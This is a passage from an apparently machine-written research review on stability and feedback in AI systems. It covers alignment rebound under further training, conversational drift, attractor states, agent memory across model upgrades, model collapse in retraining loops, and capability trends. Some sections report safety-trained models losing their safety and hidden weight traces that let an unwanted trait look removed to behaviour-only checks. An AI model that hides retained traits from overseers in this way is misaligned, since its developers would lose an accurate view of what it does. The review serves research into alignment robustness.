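driving = aN₊ − (1 − a)N₋

N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow the model's aligned and unaligned answers are. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, which is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. The change in s is proportional to s(1 − s) times the sum of the two forces, and adding them gives

change in s ∝ s(1 − s)(a − s)(N₊ + N₋)

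The stable state is therefore s = a, the share of aligned answers in the current training data. If a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and N₊ and N₋ are both 0.5, the rebound force is −0.4. Training data that is 90% aligned supplies a driving force of +0.4, so s stays at 0.9. Data that is half aligned supplies no driving force, so s falls towards 0.5. Narrower answers make s change faster but don't affect its final value.

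So further training has a restoring force, but it pulls the model towards the current data. Pretraining matters because it set the starting weights. This simple case also has no fold, since each value of a between 0 and 1 has only one stable state.

In experiments on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, Huang and colleagues found that safety-trained models soon became unsafe again when trained on unsafe answers. Models that had become broadly misaligned through training on bad answers also recovered within a few steps of training on good ones. The length of the original training made little difference to this rebound.

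They also found that models trained on narrow safety data, such as refusals from a fixed template, lost their safety faster than models trained on varied data. This happened even when the later training used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset they treated as unrelated to safety. But Alpaca was not a neutral test, because they had trained every model on it before the safety training, and training on it again would be expected to restore the earlier behaviour.

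*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a result that challenges elasticity more directly. Aligned models went through a long course of further training meant only to improve their capabilities, and their rate of misaligned answers stayed about where alignment training had left it. A pull that acted whenever training continued should have returned the rate to its level at the end of pretraining. The equation is consistent with this result, because both forces are weak when the new data has little to do with the trait.

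*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still describes the pretraining data as the source of an elastic force. Unequal amounts of data may well explain why alignment is fragile, but these experiments give little reason to think that old data keeps exerting a force on a model after developers stop training on it.

### When behaviour returns but the weights do not

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model has fully recovered once its earlier behavior returns. They trained models on a trait, reversed it until the score returned to near its starting level, and then trained on the trait again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the trait. This held for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and broad misalignment.

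The models' scores had recovered, but their weights still held a trace of the earlier training. A similar hidden difference could explain the crossing curves in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Such differences could also lead a developer who checks only behaviour to conclude wrongly that an unwanted trait is gone.

Knowledge that developers have removed from finished weights often returns with further training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a leftover trace may explain this too, in which case the removal only suppressed the knowledge. Models trained on data filtered to exclude the knowledge acquire it more slowly. The return of knowledge is not by itself evidence of a restoring force, because the new training may simply teach it again.

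### Conversations that settle down

A chat model's weights don't change while people use it. Each answer depends on the text so far, so the text is the state, and starting a new conversation resets it.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions settles at an equilibrium, rather than growing with every turn as people often assume. In one task, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asked for a casual style. At each turn, the researchers measured the divergence, D, between a model's predictions for the next token and those of GPT-4.1. D fluctuated over eight turns but did not keep growing.

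To look for a restoring force, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t)

A negative b means a high divergence tends to fall, which the researchers interpret as a restoring force. The multiplier is 1 + b. In half of the runs, they also reminded the model of its instructions.

| Model | Reminders | b | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 |
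| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | No | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | No | −1.43 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 |

Most of these slopes are close to −1, the value expected if nothing carried over between turns. If every D is an independent draw around the same average, an unusually high D will probably be followed by a lower one, just as a roll of six is usually followed by a lower roll. A line fitted to independent draws should explain about half of the variance in the changes, and the fitted line explained 49% for two of the three models without reminders. The fits therefore give little evidence of a restoring force from one turn to the next.

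The last row more likely reflects the small amount of data than the unstable conversation it implies, in which disturbances would alternate in sign and grow. Eight turns provide only seven changes. The finding that divergence stayed bounded is more reliable, though eight turns is a short conversation.

Dongre and colleagues also had models play customers of an airline or a shop. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised an AI judge's rating from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Divergence sometimes rose again afterwards. Reminders did not always help in the rewriting task, where the larger Llama model's estimated equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with them.

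A better way to measure carry-over is to keep the question the same and change what came before it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports such a test on a Llama model. The model was noticeably more likely to refuse after earlier refusals and to flatter after earlier flattery, while earlier factual errors had little effect. The multiplier can therefore differ between traits within one conversation.

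### Pressure applied and withdrawn

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens when a user insists on a wrong answer and then takes it back. He used seven models and two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. For each of the 14 combinations, he compared the probability of the wrong answer after the pressure with its probability in a clean conversation.

The earlier pressure often still had a large effect after the model was asked to ignore it. Mistral-7B was still 25 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer than in a clean conversation on one set of questions, and 66 points more likely on the other. Retractions, stronger instructions and requests to double-check restored clean behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the messages that contained the pressure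 restored it in all 14. In a more detailed test, clean behaviour returned fully only after every such message was deleted.

Shnaidman calls the remaining effect hysteresis, but it isn't clear that the condition was ever reversed, because the model still reads the old messages after the user stops pressing. The test also scores the answer right after the retraction, so it can't show whether the effect would fade over later turns. A lasting second state would require the effect to sustain itself, for example because each wrong answer made the next one likely.

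Deleting the messages worked because the models' weights, and therefore their capability, had not changed. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the pressure in the text also raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, but the evidence came from the benchmark itself, so this was closer to supplying the answer than to a natural recovery.

### Recurring end states

Some conversations seem to end the same way however they begin. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies this using an idea from research on human culture. One model rewrites a text, the next rewrites the result, and so on down a chain. If the rewriting consistently favours certain features, very different starting texts should converge on an attractor, a form that further rewriting hardly changes.

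An attractor can be a cycle of texts rather than a single text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle between two versions. A generation map can also settle into a two-state cycle once its multiplier falls below −1.

The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card after observing conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of these conversations, according to Ko and Geiping, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. In *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer of Bowman and Fish compared the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. Even when a model had a specific task, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns, according to a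 passage of the card quoted on Astral Codex Ten.

One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received. In that case, the multiplier is above 1 early in the conversation, so small tendencies grow, and the conversation settles only when that growth stops.

The end state differs between generations of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later experiment with 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. Consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4 (about 35%) and Sonnet 4 (about 72%). The most common topic was performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). These are counts of topics, so they don't contradict the 90% figure for Opus 4. The attractor seems to be specific to a model and does not reliably appear in its successors.

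Other companies' models have their own end states. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that these were roughly consistent across five opening prompts. But all five invited the model to talk freely about anything, so they covered a narrow range of starting points. *mapping llm attractor states* looked for several attractors in one model. Ko and Geiping report that it found distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3, and that the opening conversation predicted which one a run would reach. Such clusters would be closer to alternative stable states.

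Ko and Geiping compared models more systematically, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into 384 numbers representing its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations began close to those of other models and ended in a region typical of that model. The endings were similar when they repeated some debates with three random seeds, and also when they removed the assigned sides.

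The score they used to show that these regions are separate is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance already includes both models' spreads, so the score is always above 1, and two identical clusters would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plots of the conversations are better evidence.

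When different models debated each other, their endings were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, covering 27% of the distance on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, covering 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. Changing the partner changes the conditions, so these debates do not test whether a model returns to its usual region after a disturbance. A researcher could test this by replacing one partner for a few turns, bringing back the original, and comparing the ending with that of an undisturbed copy of the debate.

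### Changing the model and keeping the memory

Because an agent's notes, skill library and code can outlast its model, whatever they carry over can survive a complete turnover of the weights.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured how well stored facts survive a change of model. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and had two models of similar size, Llama and Qwen, store and read the histories in different formats. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

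| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Records in a fixed format | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Records in a fixed format | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Qwen wrote better notes than Llama, so Llama did better after inheriting Qwen's notes and Qwen did worse after inheriting Llama's. With fixed records, it made little difference which model had written them. The multiplier was therefore close to zero, even though the new model inherited a great deal.

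About 80% of the shortfall in accuracy came from information that a model lost or damaged when it wrote the notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history never brought accuracy up to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, while Llama always ran out of space before it finished. An archive of the original history can therefore act as a restoring force if the new model can use it.

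Memory can also pass on lessons, if the earlier model wrote them down. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes by GPT-6-Astra improved other models' control of a robot across 26 tasks. But GPT-6-Astra always closed the gripper fully on a lifted object, so it never wrote that step down, and models that didn't already do it did not learn to.

Full records of past work can pass on habits that nobody wrote down as lessons. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. They scored how far the new model's behaviour moved towards the old one's, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete match. This score is close to a direct measurement of the multiplier.

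When a Qwen model with 27 billion weights took over a shopping task from one with 4 billion, it mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model had. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points. The gap between the two models working alone was nearly 50 points. Some of the gain came from inheriting better purchases, but a smaller effect remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures before the switch.

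Summarising the history weakened the transfer of habits between models, which helped the large Qwen model but hurt the small one. When the large model took over from the small one, its average success rate was 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with a summary. When the small model took over from the large one, a summary cut its success rate from 28.6% to 14.7%.

Choi and colleagues also switched between a weak and a strong model three times within a series, which is close to raising and lowering a condition while the state carries over. They scored everything after the first switch. With the two Qwen models and full histories, shopping runs scored 45.6% when they began with the strong model and 23.5% when they began with the weak one. The strong-first runs scored higher even though the strong model handled only one of their three scored blocks, compared with two in the weak-first runs.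 Starting with the strong model gave a higher score in seven of the eight comparisons with full histories.

The order of the models clearly mattered, but this does not necessarily mean that the agent had two stable states. Earlier purchases and travel plans also stayed in place, and the series were too short to show whether the effect of order would fade. The effect also depended on the form of the memory. When the researchers summarised the weak model's work before each handover to the strong one, all four pairs of models did better at travel planning in runs that began with the weak model.

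Restoring an agent's instructions may not restore its behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers changed two sentences of an agent's self-description, let the agent build up memories, and then put the original sentences back. Its responses remained almost as far from the original ones as they had been before the sentences were restored. But the researchers didn't test restoring the instructions and clearing the memory together, so the results don't show whether the memories were responsible or the responses were just very sensitive to any change in the text.

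*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports a clearer loop in an agent whose scaffolding stores its mood as a number. The researchers lowered the mood, let it recover, and measured the area between the two paths. The area was zero without a stored mood, 4.4 with a simple memory of it, 6.9 with moderate inertia added, and 21.2 with strong inertia. Because the researchers built this memory into the scaffolding, the loop does not show a property of the model itself. A lag alone can also produce such a loop, without a fold.

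## Retraining loops in which each model shapes the next one's data

Training every model from random weights does not guarantee a multiplier of zero, because one model can still influence the next one's training data. A video platform's recommendations affect what people watch, and the platform trains its next model on the viewing records. Chatbots write text that ends up on web pages, and later chatbots train on those pages. In these loops the data carry the state from one model to the next, and the generation map is the whole cycle of using a model, collecting data and training again. Researchers have solved several such maps exactly, so we can check them for a fold.

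### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

θ(n+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(n))

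which they call repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if the rule returns the same model, so a performatively stable model is a fixed point of the generation map. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the environment has no memory in this basic version. It reacts to each model as if no other had come before.

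Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the sensitivity of the data, ε, is smaller than γ/β, where γ is the curvature of the loss and β is its smoothness. Sensitivity is the furthest the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to produce the other. Smoothness is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. Curvature is the least the slope can change when the parameters move by one unit.

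If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart, so at any parameter setting the slopes of the average losses on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. The first loss has a slope of zero at its minimum, so the second has a slope of at most βεd there. Because the second loss's slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, its minimum is at most βεd/γ away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, at most 60% of a disturbance remains after each round.

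The argument also rules out a fold as long as the condition holds. Retraining would leave two performatively stable models the same distance apart, but under the condition it must shrink that distance, so there can be only one stable model.

Beyond γ/β, retraining may still converge but is not guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data respond abruptly to the model's prediction. The outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that there can be several stable models, and according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), there may be none when feedback is strong.

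### Slowing down without a fold

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a case simple enough to solve even when the feedback is strong. Suppose a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. The average watch time is

αf* + βf

where f* is the quality of the video, f is the platform's prediction, and α and β say how much each matters. (This β is a feedback strength and has nothing to do with the smoothness above.)

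The platform trains its next model to minimise the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. If a video's average watch time is w, the best prediction p makes (p − w)² + δp² as small as possible. Setting the slope to zero gives p = w/(1 + δ), so the generation map is

f(n+1) = (αf* + βf(n))/(1 + δ)

It has one fixed point, αf*/(1 + δ − β), and a multiplier of β/(1 + δ). In the table, αf* = 1 and there is no penalty.

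| β | Fixed point | Share of a disturbance left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | none | 100% |
| 1.1 | −10, unstable | 259% |

Recovery slows as β approaches 1, as it does near a fold. Here, though, the stable prediction grows towards infinity instead of meeting an unstable state. At β = 1 no stable prediction exists, because every round adds another αf* to the prediction. When β exceeds 1, the loop diverges.

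There is no hysteresis either. If β rises from 0.9 to 1.1 for ten rounds, the prediction climbs from 10 to about 42. When β returns to 0.9, the prediction falls back toward 10, with about a third of the excess left after ten more rounds. The limited length of real videos would cap the prediction, but it would fall from the cap in the same way.

The penalty can stabilize a loop that would otherwise diverge. With β = 1.1 and δ = 1, the multiplier is 0.55 and the prediction settles at 1.1, which is only half the actual watch time, but the ranking of the videos is still right. Hardt also shows that a platform can get the right ranking without a penalty if it rescales its predictions to the same overall size after each round. Even if a click depends 90% on the display and 10% on quality, retraining eventually ranks by quality.

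Hardt gives a way to measure the multiplier from three successive models without disturbing the loop. If a prediction goes from 4 to 4.6 to 5.14, the second change is 0.9 times the first, so the multiplier is 0.9. This works only if conditions stay the same and noise is negligible. Once a loop has settled, the changes come only from noise, and the same calculation gives about −(1 − m)/2 on average, where m is the true multiplier. If m is 0.9, the result is about −0.05, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that almost nothing carries over from one model to the next.

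Each round of retraining adds noise because it uses a limited sample. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, work out the effect of this noise for a model that predicts an average, where the prediction shifts the average. In the long run, the squared distance from the fixed point averages s²/(1 − m²), where s² is now the sampling error of one round. Both classic warning signals therefore appear as the feedback strengthens, even though there is no fold.

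The signals can also conflict, with recovery slowing while variance falls. Kabra and Patel propose, as one remedy, penalising each model for differing from its predecessor. In their example, a penalty of strength k changes the multiplier from m to (m + k)/(1 + k) and divides the sampling error s² by (1 + k)². With m = 0.5 and k = 1, the multiplier rises to 0.75, so the loop recovers more slowly, but it looks steadier because the variance falls from 1.33s² to 0.57s².

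A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Kabra and Patel also consider a prediction that affects both the average and the spread of the outcomes. Retraining does not account for its own effect on the spread, and with m = 0.9 and a fairly weak effect of 0.1, it settles on a model with twice the lowest achievable loss.

### Language models that learn from their predecessors' text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models. Let P* be the probabilities of the next token in human text, and let P(n) be those of model n. If a share λ of the next model's training data comes from model n and the rest is new human text, and if training works perfectly, the next model reproduces the mixture:

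P(n+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(n)

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P(n+1) − P* = λ(P(n) − P*)

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ, the share of model-written text in the training data. After ten rounds, 35% of the original gap remains at λ = 0.9 and 90% at λ = 0.99. For any λ below 1, the only fixed point is a model that matches human text, and every starting model converges to it. At λ = 1, nothing changes from round to round, so every model is a fixed point and there is no restoring force.

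The gap can disappear even if the human share shrinks every round, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. If the share falls as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the sum has no limit, and the gap after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original. If the share starts at ½ and halves every round, the sum never exceeds 1, and the gap levels off at about 29% of the original.

Developers usually keep their old data, which changes the result. Suppose the pool holds N units of text, and the current model matches it perfectly. The developer adds g units written by that model and r units of new human text. The model's text has the same distribution as the pool, so it changes only the pool's size. The new pool is a mixture of N + g parts P(n) and r parts P*, and the gap shrinks by the factor

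1 − r/(N + g + r)

The pool grows by r + g each round, so in round n this factor is roughly 1 − a/n, where a = r/(r + g) is the human share of the additions. The logarithm of the gap therefore falls by about a/n in round n and by about a ln n over n rounds, so the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−a). The table assumes that the first pool is as large as one round's additions.

| Human share of new text | Old data discarded, after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | All data kept, after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
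|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost none | 34% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 81% | 66% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 98% | 96% |

When all data is kept, the multiplier moves slowly towards 1 only because the pool is growing. The return rate therefore falls towards zero even though the loop is not approaching a bifurcation, so someone who measured only that rate could misread the fall as a sign of one.

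These results are weak evidence about capability. The gap measures how far a model's text is from human text, and a model with no gap would reproduce human mistakes at the human rate. Developers often want model-written data because it is better than average human text, as when Upstage kept only programming tasks that passed a test. In such cases, a wider gap may mean a more capable model. The calculation also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it cannot describe a loop that gets worse as errors accumulate.

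### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) study models trained on the output of earlier models. They use the term "model collapse" for a degenerative process in which these models represent the original data less and less accurately. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The researchers attribute this mainly to the limited size of each sample, and to a lesser extent to models that cannot represent the data exactly and to imperfect training methods.

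Rare words can drop out of a dataset by chance. A word expected to appear three times has about a 5% chance of not appearing at all, and a word expected to appear once has a 37% chance. If the next model learns only from that dataset, neither it nor its successors will produce the missing word. After enough rounds, only one word or phrase remains.

Something similar happens to a bell curve if each round draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The new variance equals the old one on average, but the typical variance falls by about 1% per round, because the changes multiply and a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. After 500 rounds, the typical variance is below 1% of the original.

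The defects that Shumailov and colleagues call irreversible are permanent only while the loop gets no human data. Any steady supply of human text reintroduces the missing words, and the gap between their expected frequency and the human level then shrinks by the factor λ each round. Collapse is therefore a poor candidate for hysteresis, because in these simple cases no second stable state would survive once human data came back.

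In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue blocks of the original text, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also saw a random 10% of the real articles, the damage was minor, although those models trained for ten epochs per round instead of five.

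The networks started from pretrained weights, which kept them closer to human text than the training data alone would have. The method of generating text probably moved them further from it, because searching for the most likely continuation would have removed unusual phrasing even with an unlimited sample.

### Fresh data and old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not throw away their old data. They trained a new language model from random weights in every round, using a collection of simple children's stories. In one version, they replaced the previous dataset with each model's stories, and in another they added the stories to it. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories for a network with 9 million weights.

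| Training data | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and all generated stories | 1.82 | 1.74 | not run |
| Latest model's stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Latest model's stories only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | not run |
| Latest model's stories only, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

Three larger networks, with up to 126 million weights, showed the same pattern. The improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 is probably partly due to longer training, because each model made one pass through a dataset that kept growing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment compares keeping a fixed early source with losing it.

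Accumulating data helped some models more than others. The loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds for a model that generates molecular structures. It still rose for a model that generates faces, though much more slowly than when data were replaced, and details such as glasses became rare.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Call the error after the first round 1. If data are replaced, every round adds an independent error of the same size, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n. If data accumulate, round n contributes only one nth of the dataset, so its squared error counts for 1/n². The total is

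1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The multiplier is exactly 1 in both versions, so this bounded error is not a sign of a restoring force. When data accumulates, an unusually bad batch in round 5 shifts the model by a fifth of that batch's error, and the shift never fades. Accumulation makes the shocks smaller, but the system needs fresh human data to recover from them. In Hardt's formula, the gap does not shrink at all when r is zero.

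Different definitions of collapse help explain some conflicting claims. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing as collapse, while other researchers include any lasting departure from the original data. An error that stops growing but never fades counts as collapse only under the second definition.

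In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on a fixed set of real images plus R generated images for every real one. They prove that retraining returns to the best available model after a small disturbance if R is below ½, or below a somewhat lower limit if the model cannot represent the real images exactly. For a model that can, the multiplier is at most R/(1 − R). This bound is cautious, giving 0.67 at R = 0.4, where Hardt's formula gives 0.29, the share of generated images in the mixture.

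In the experiments, a diffusion model trained on 50,000 small photographs remained stable at every R from 0 to 1. The same type of model trained on 70,000 faces was stable only when R was below 0.5. Every model trained only on its own images deteriorated. Each round resumed from the previous checkpoint, so the weights carried over as well as the data, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two. The theorem also applies only to models that start near the best one, so it does not rule out other stable states.

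More recent experiments mostly vary the mix of fresh and generated data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator's output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a harsher test for language models, in which the latest model rewrites the entire dataset each round and the researchers add a fixed amount of new human text. With perfect training, the gap between the model's text and human text would halve each time the dataset doubled in size. Real training adds errors to the whole dataset each round, whereas an ordinary archive keeps its old text unchanged.

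*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) claims to have found a critical transition in an image model trained on its own output. It describes the model's collapse, after 24 generations, as a sharp shift in the network's internal activity. By the 39th generation, a classifier trained on the model's images did no better than chance. With an extra training term that kept the activity near a critical level, the classifier still reached more than 90% accuracy. The extra term is a useful way to delay collapse, but the sharp shift alone does not establish a fold. Reintroducing real images in small steps, and checking when the images became varied again, would test for one.

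### Loops with more than one stable state

The loops solved above have a single stable state because each model reproduces its training mixture in proportion. The way developers generate text can change those proportions. They often use a sampling temperature T below 1, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, making likely tokens even likelier. In the table of losses, "favouring likely words" refers to this kind of sampling, with T = 0.3.

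Take a sentence that can continue with either of two words, and let x be the probability that the model gives the first. At T = 0.5, the first word appears in the generated text with frequency x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). If people use it with frequency p, then

x(n+1) = (1 − λ)p + λx(n)²/(x(n)² + (1 − x(n))²)

This map is an illustration, like the earlier toy map with a fold, but each of its parts represents a common practice. The table shows where x settles at λ = 0.8 as human usage slowly changes and then changes back.

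| Human frequency, p | Model's frequency, p rising | Model's frequency, p falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The models keep using the old word until about 88% of people have switched to the new one, then jump to the new word. When people switch back, the models keep using the new word until only 12% of people still use it. Both jumps are folds, even though every model starts from random weights.

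The steepest slope of the map is λ/T, so the folds exist only if λ is greater than T. At T = 1 there is never a fold, and the model's frequency settles at p. There is also no fold when most of the data is human, unless the temperature is very low. A small experiment could test this by training a series of models from scratch on such mixtures while moving p up and down. That would test only wording. A skill would show a similar effect only if correct and incorrect answers competed in the same way.

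Human selection might act like a low temperature if people mostly repost the kind of output that is already common. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) analyse retraining on real data mixed with outputs selected by people with different tastes. They prove convergence in some cases where the contraction argument fails, and give conditions for both stability and instability.

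A disturbance can also return to a developer through another developer's models. If company A's models pass on a share u of a disturbance to company B's, and B's pass on a share v to A's, then uv of it returns to A after two rounds. Neither company would detect this by checking its own data for its own models' text. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that several predictors of the same outcome can become unstable and even chaotic if they update too aggressively. Such overcorrection typically pushes the factor that multiplies an error each round below −1, so the warning sign would be errors that switch sign from round to round rather than slow recovery.

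*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) includes people's knowledge in the state, modelling an online archive, the people who read and write it, and the language models that learn from it. In simulations, heavy reliance on AI answers, or an archive dominated by AI text, leads to tipping points beyond which human skill collapses, the archive deteriorates and the language models eventually weaken too. Fitting the model to Wikipedia gave a contribution per unit of human skill of 0.70 before ChatGPT's release and 0.22 after it. This estimate describes the current flow of content and does not test whether a collapsed state exists.

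A 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar can also converge on a state with little shared knowledge, if AI advice replaces people's own efforts to learn. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the outcome depends on how readily people stop making that effort, which nobody has measured. It also cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That decline could be part of a slide towards a second stable state, or a gradual response that would reverse if people went back to asking each other.

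## What the record of successive frontier models shows

Frontier models, the best AI models at any given time, improve every few months. Their capability therefore has no fixed level to return to after a disturbance, so only the trend itself could be a stable state. If the trend is stable, progress should be faster than usual after a setback and slower than usual after an unexpectedly large advance, until capability returns to its earlier trend line.

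### What the scores measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, most of them software tasks, then fit a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

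The research group Epoch AI instead combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 tests to the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ converts α(C − D) into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and 88% when α(C − D) is 2. Because the tests overlap, the fit puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the published index is scaled to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

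Neither number is obviously a state variable, because a state variable has to carry a system's condition forward, and these scores can change with the tests while the model stays the same. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Scaffolding also affects the scores. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old software and 6.0 minutes with the new, although the margins of error were wide.

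A single score also leaves out differences between models that could affect their later development. The pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the earlier model o1 but a lower capability score. It might have gained more than o1 from the same further training, but the scores alone wouldn't show this.

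The public record also leaves out models that developers use only internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model in early December, scored 179.4. Unreleased models had scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Anthropic's next model will presumably build on the unreleased ones.

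### Whether the trend pulls capability back

A steady trend doesn't need a restoring force. Each generation might simply add a similar amount to whatever the last one reached:

x(n+1) = x(n) + growth + shock

The multiplier here is 1, so the effect of a chance gain or setback never fades. On a chart, this process can look much like one that returns to a fixed line, but the two differ after a disturbance. Epoch AI puts the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year, so a half-year halt would leave models 8.3 points below the trend line. With a restoring force, later models would gain more than 16.6 points a year until they were back on the line. Without one, they would improve at the usual rate and stay 8.3 points below it.

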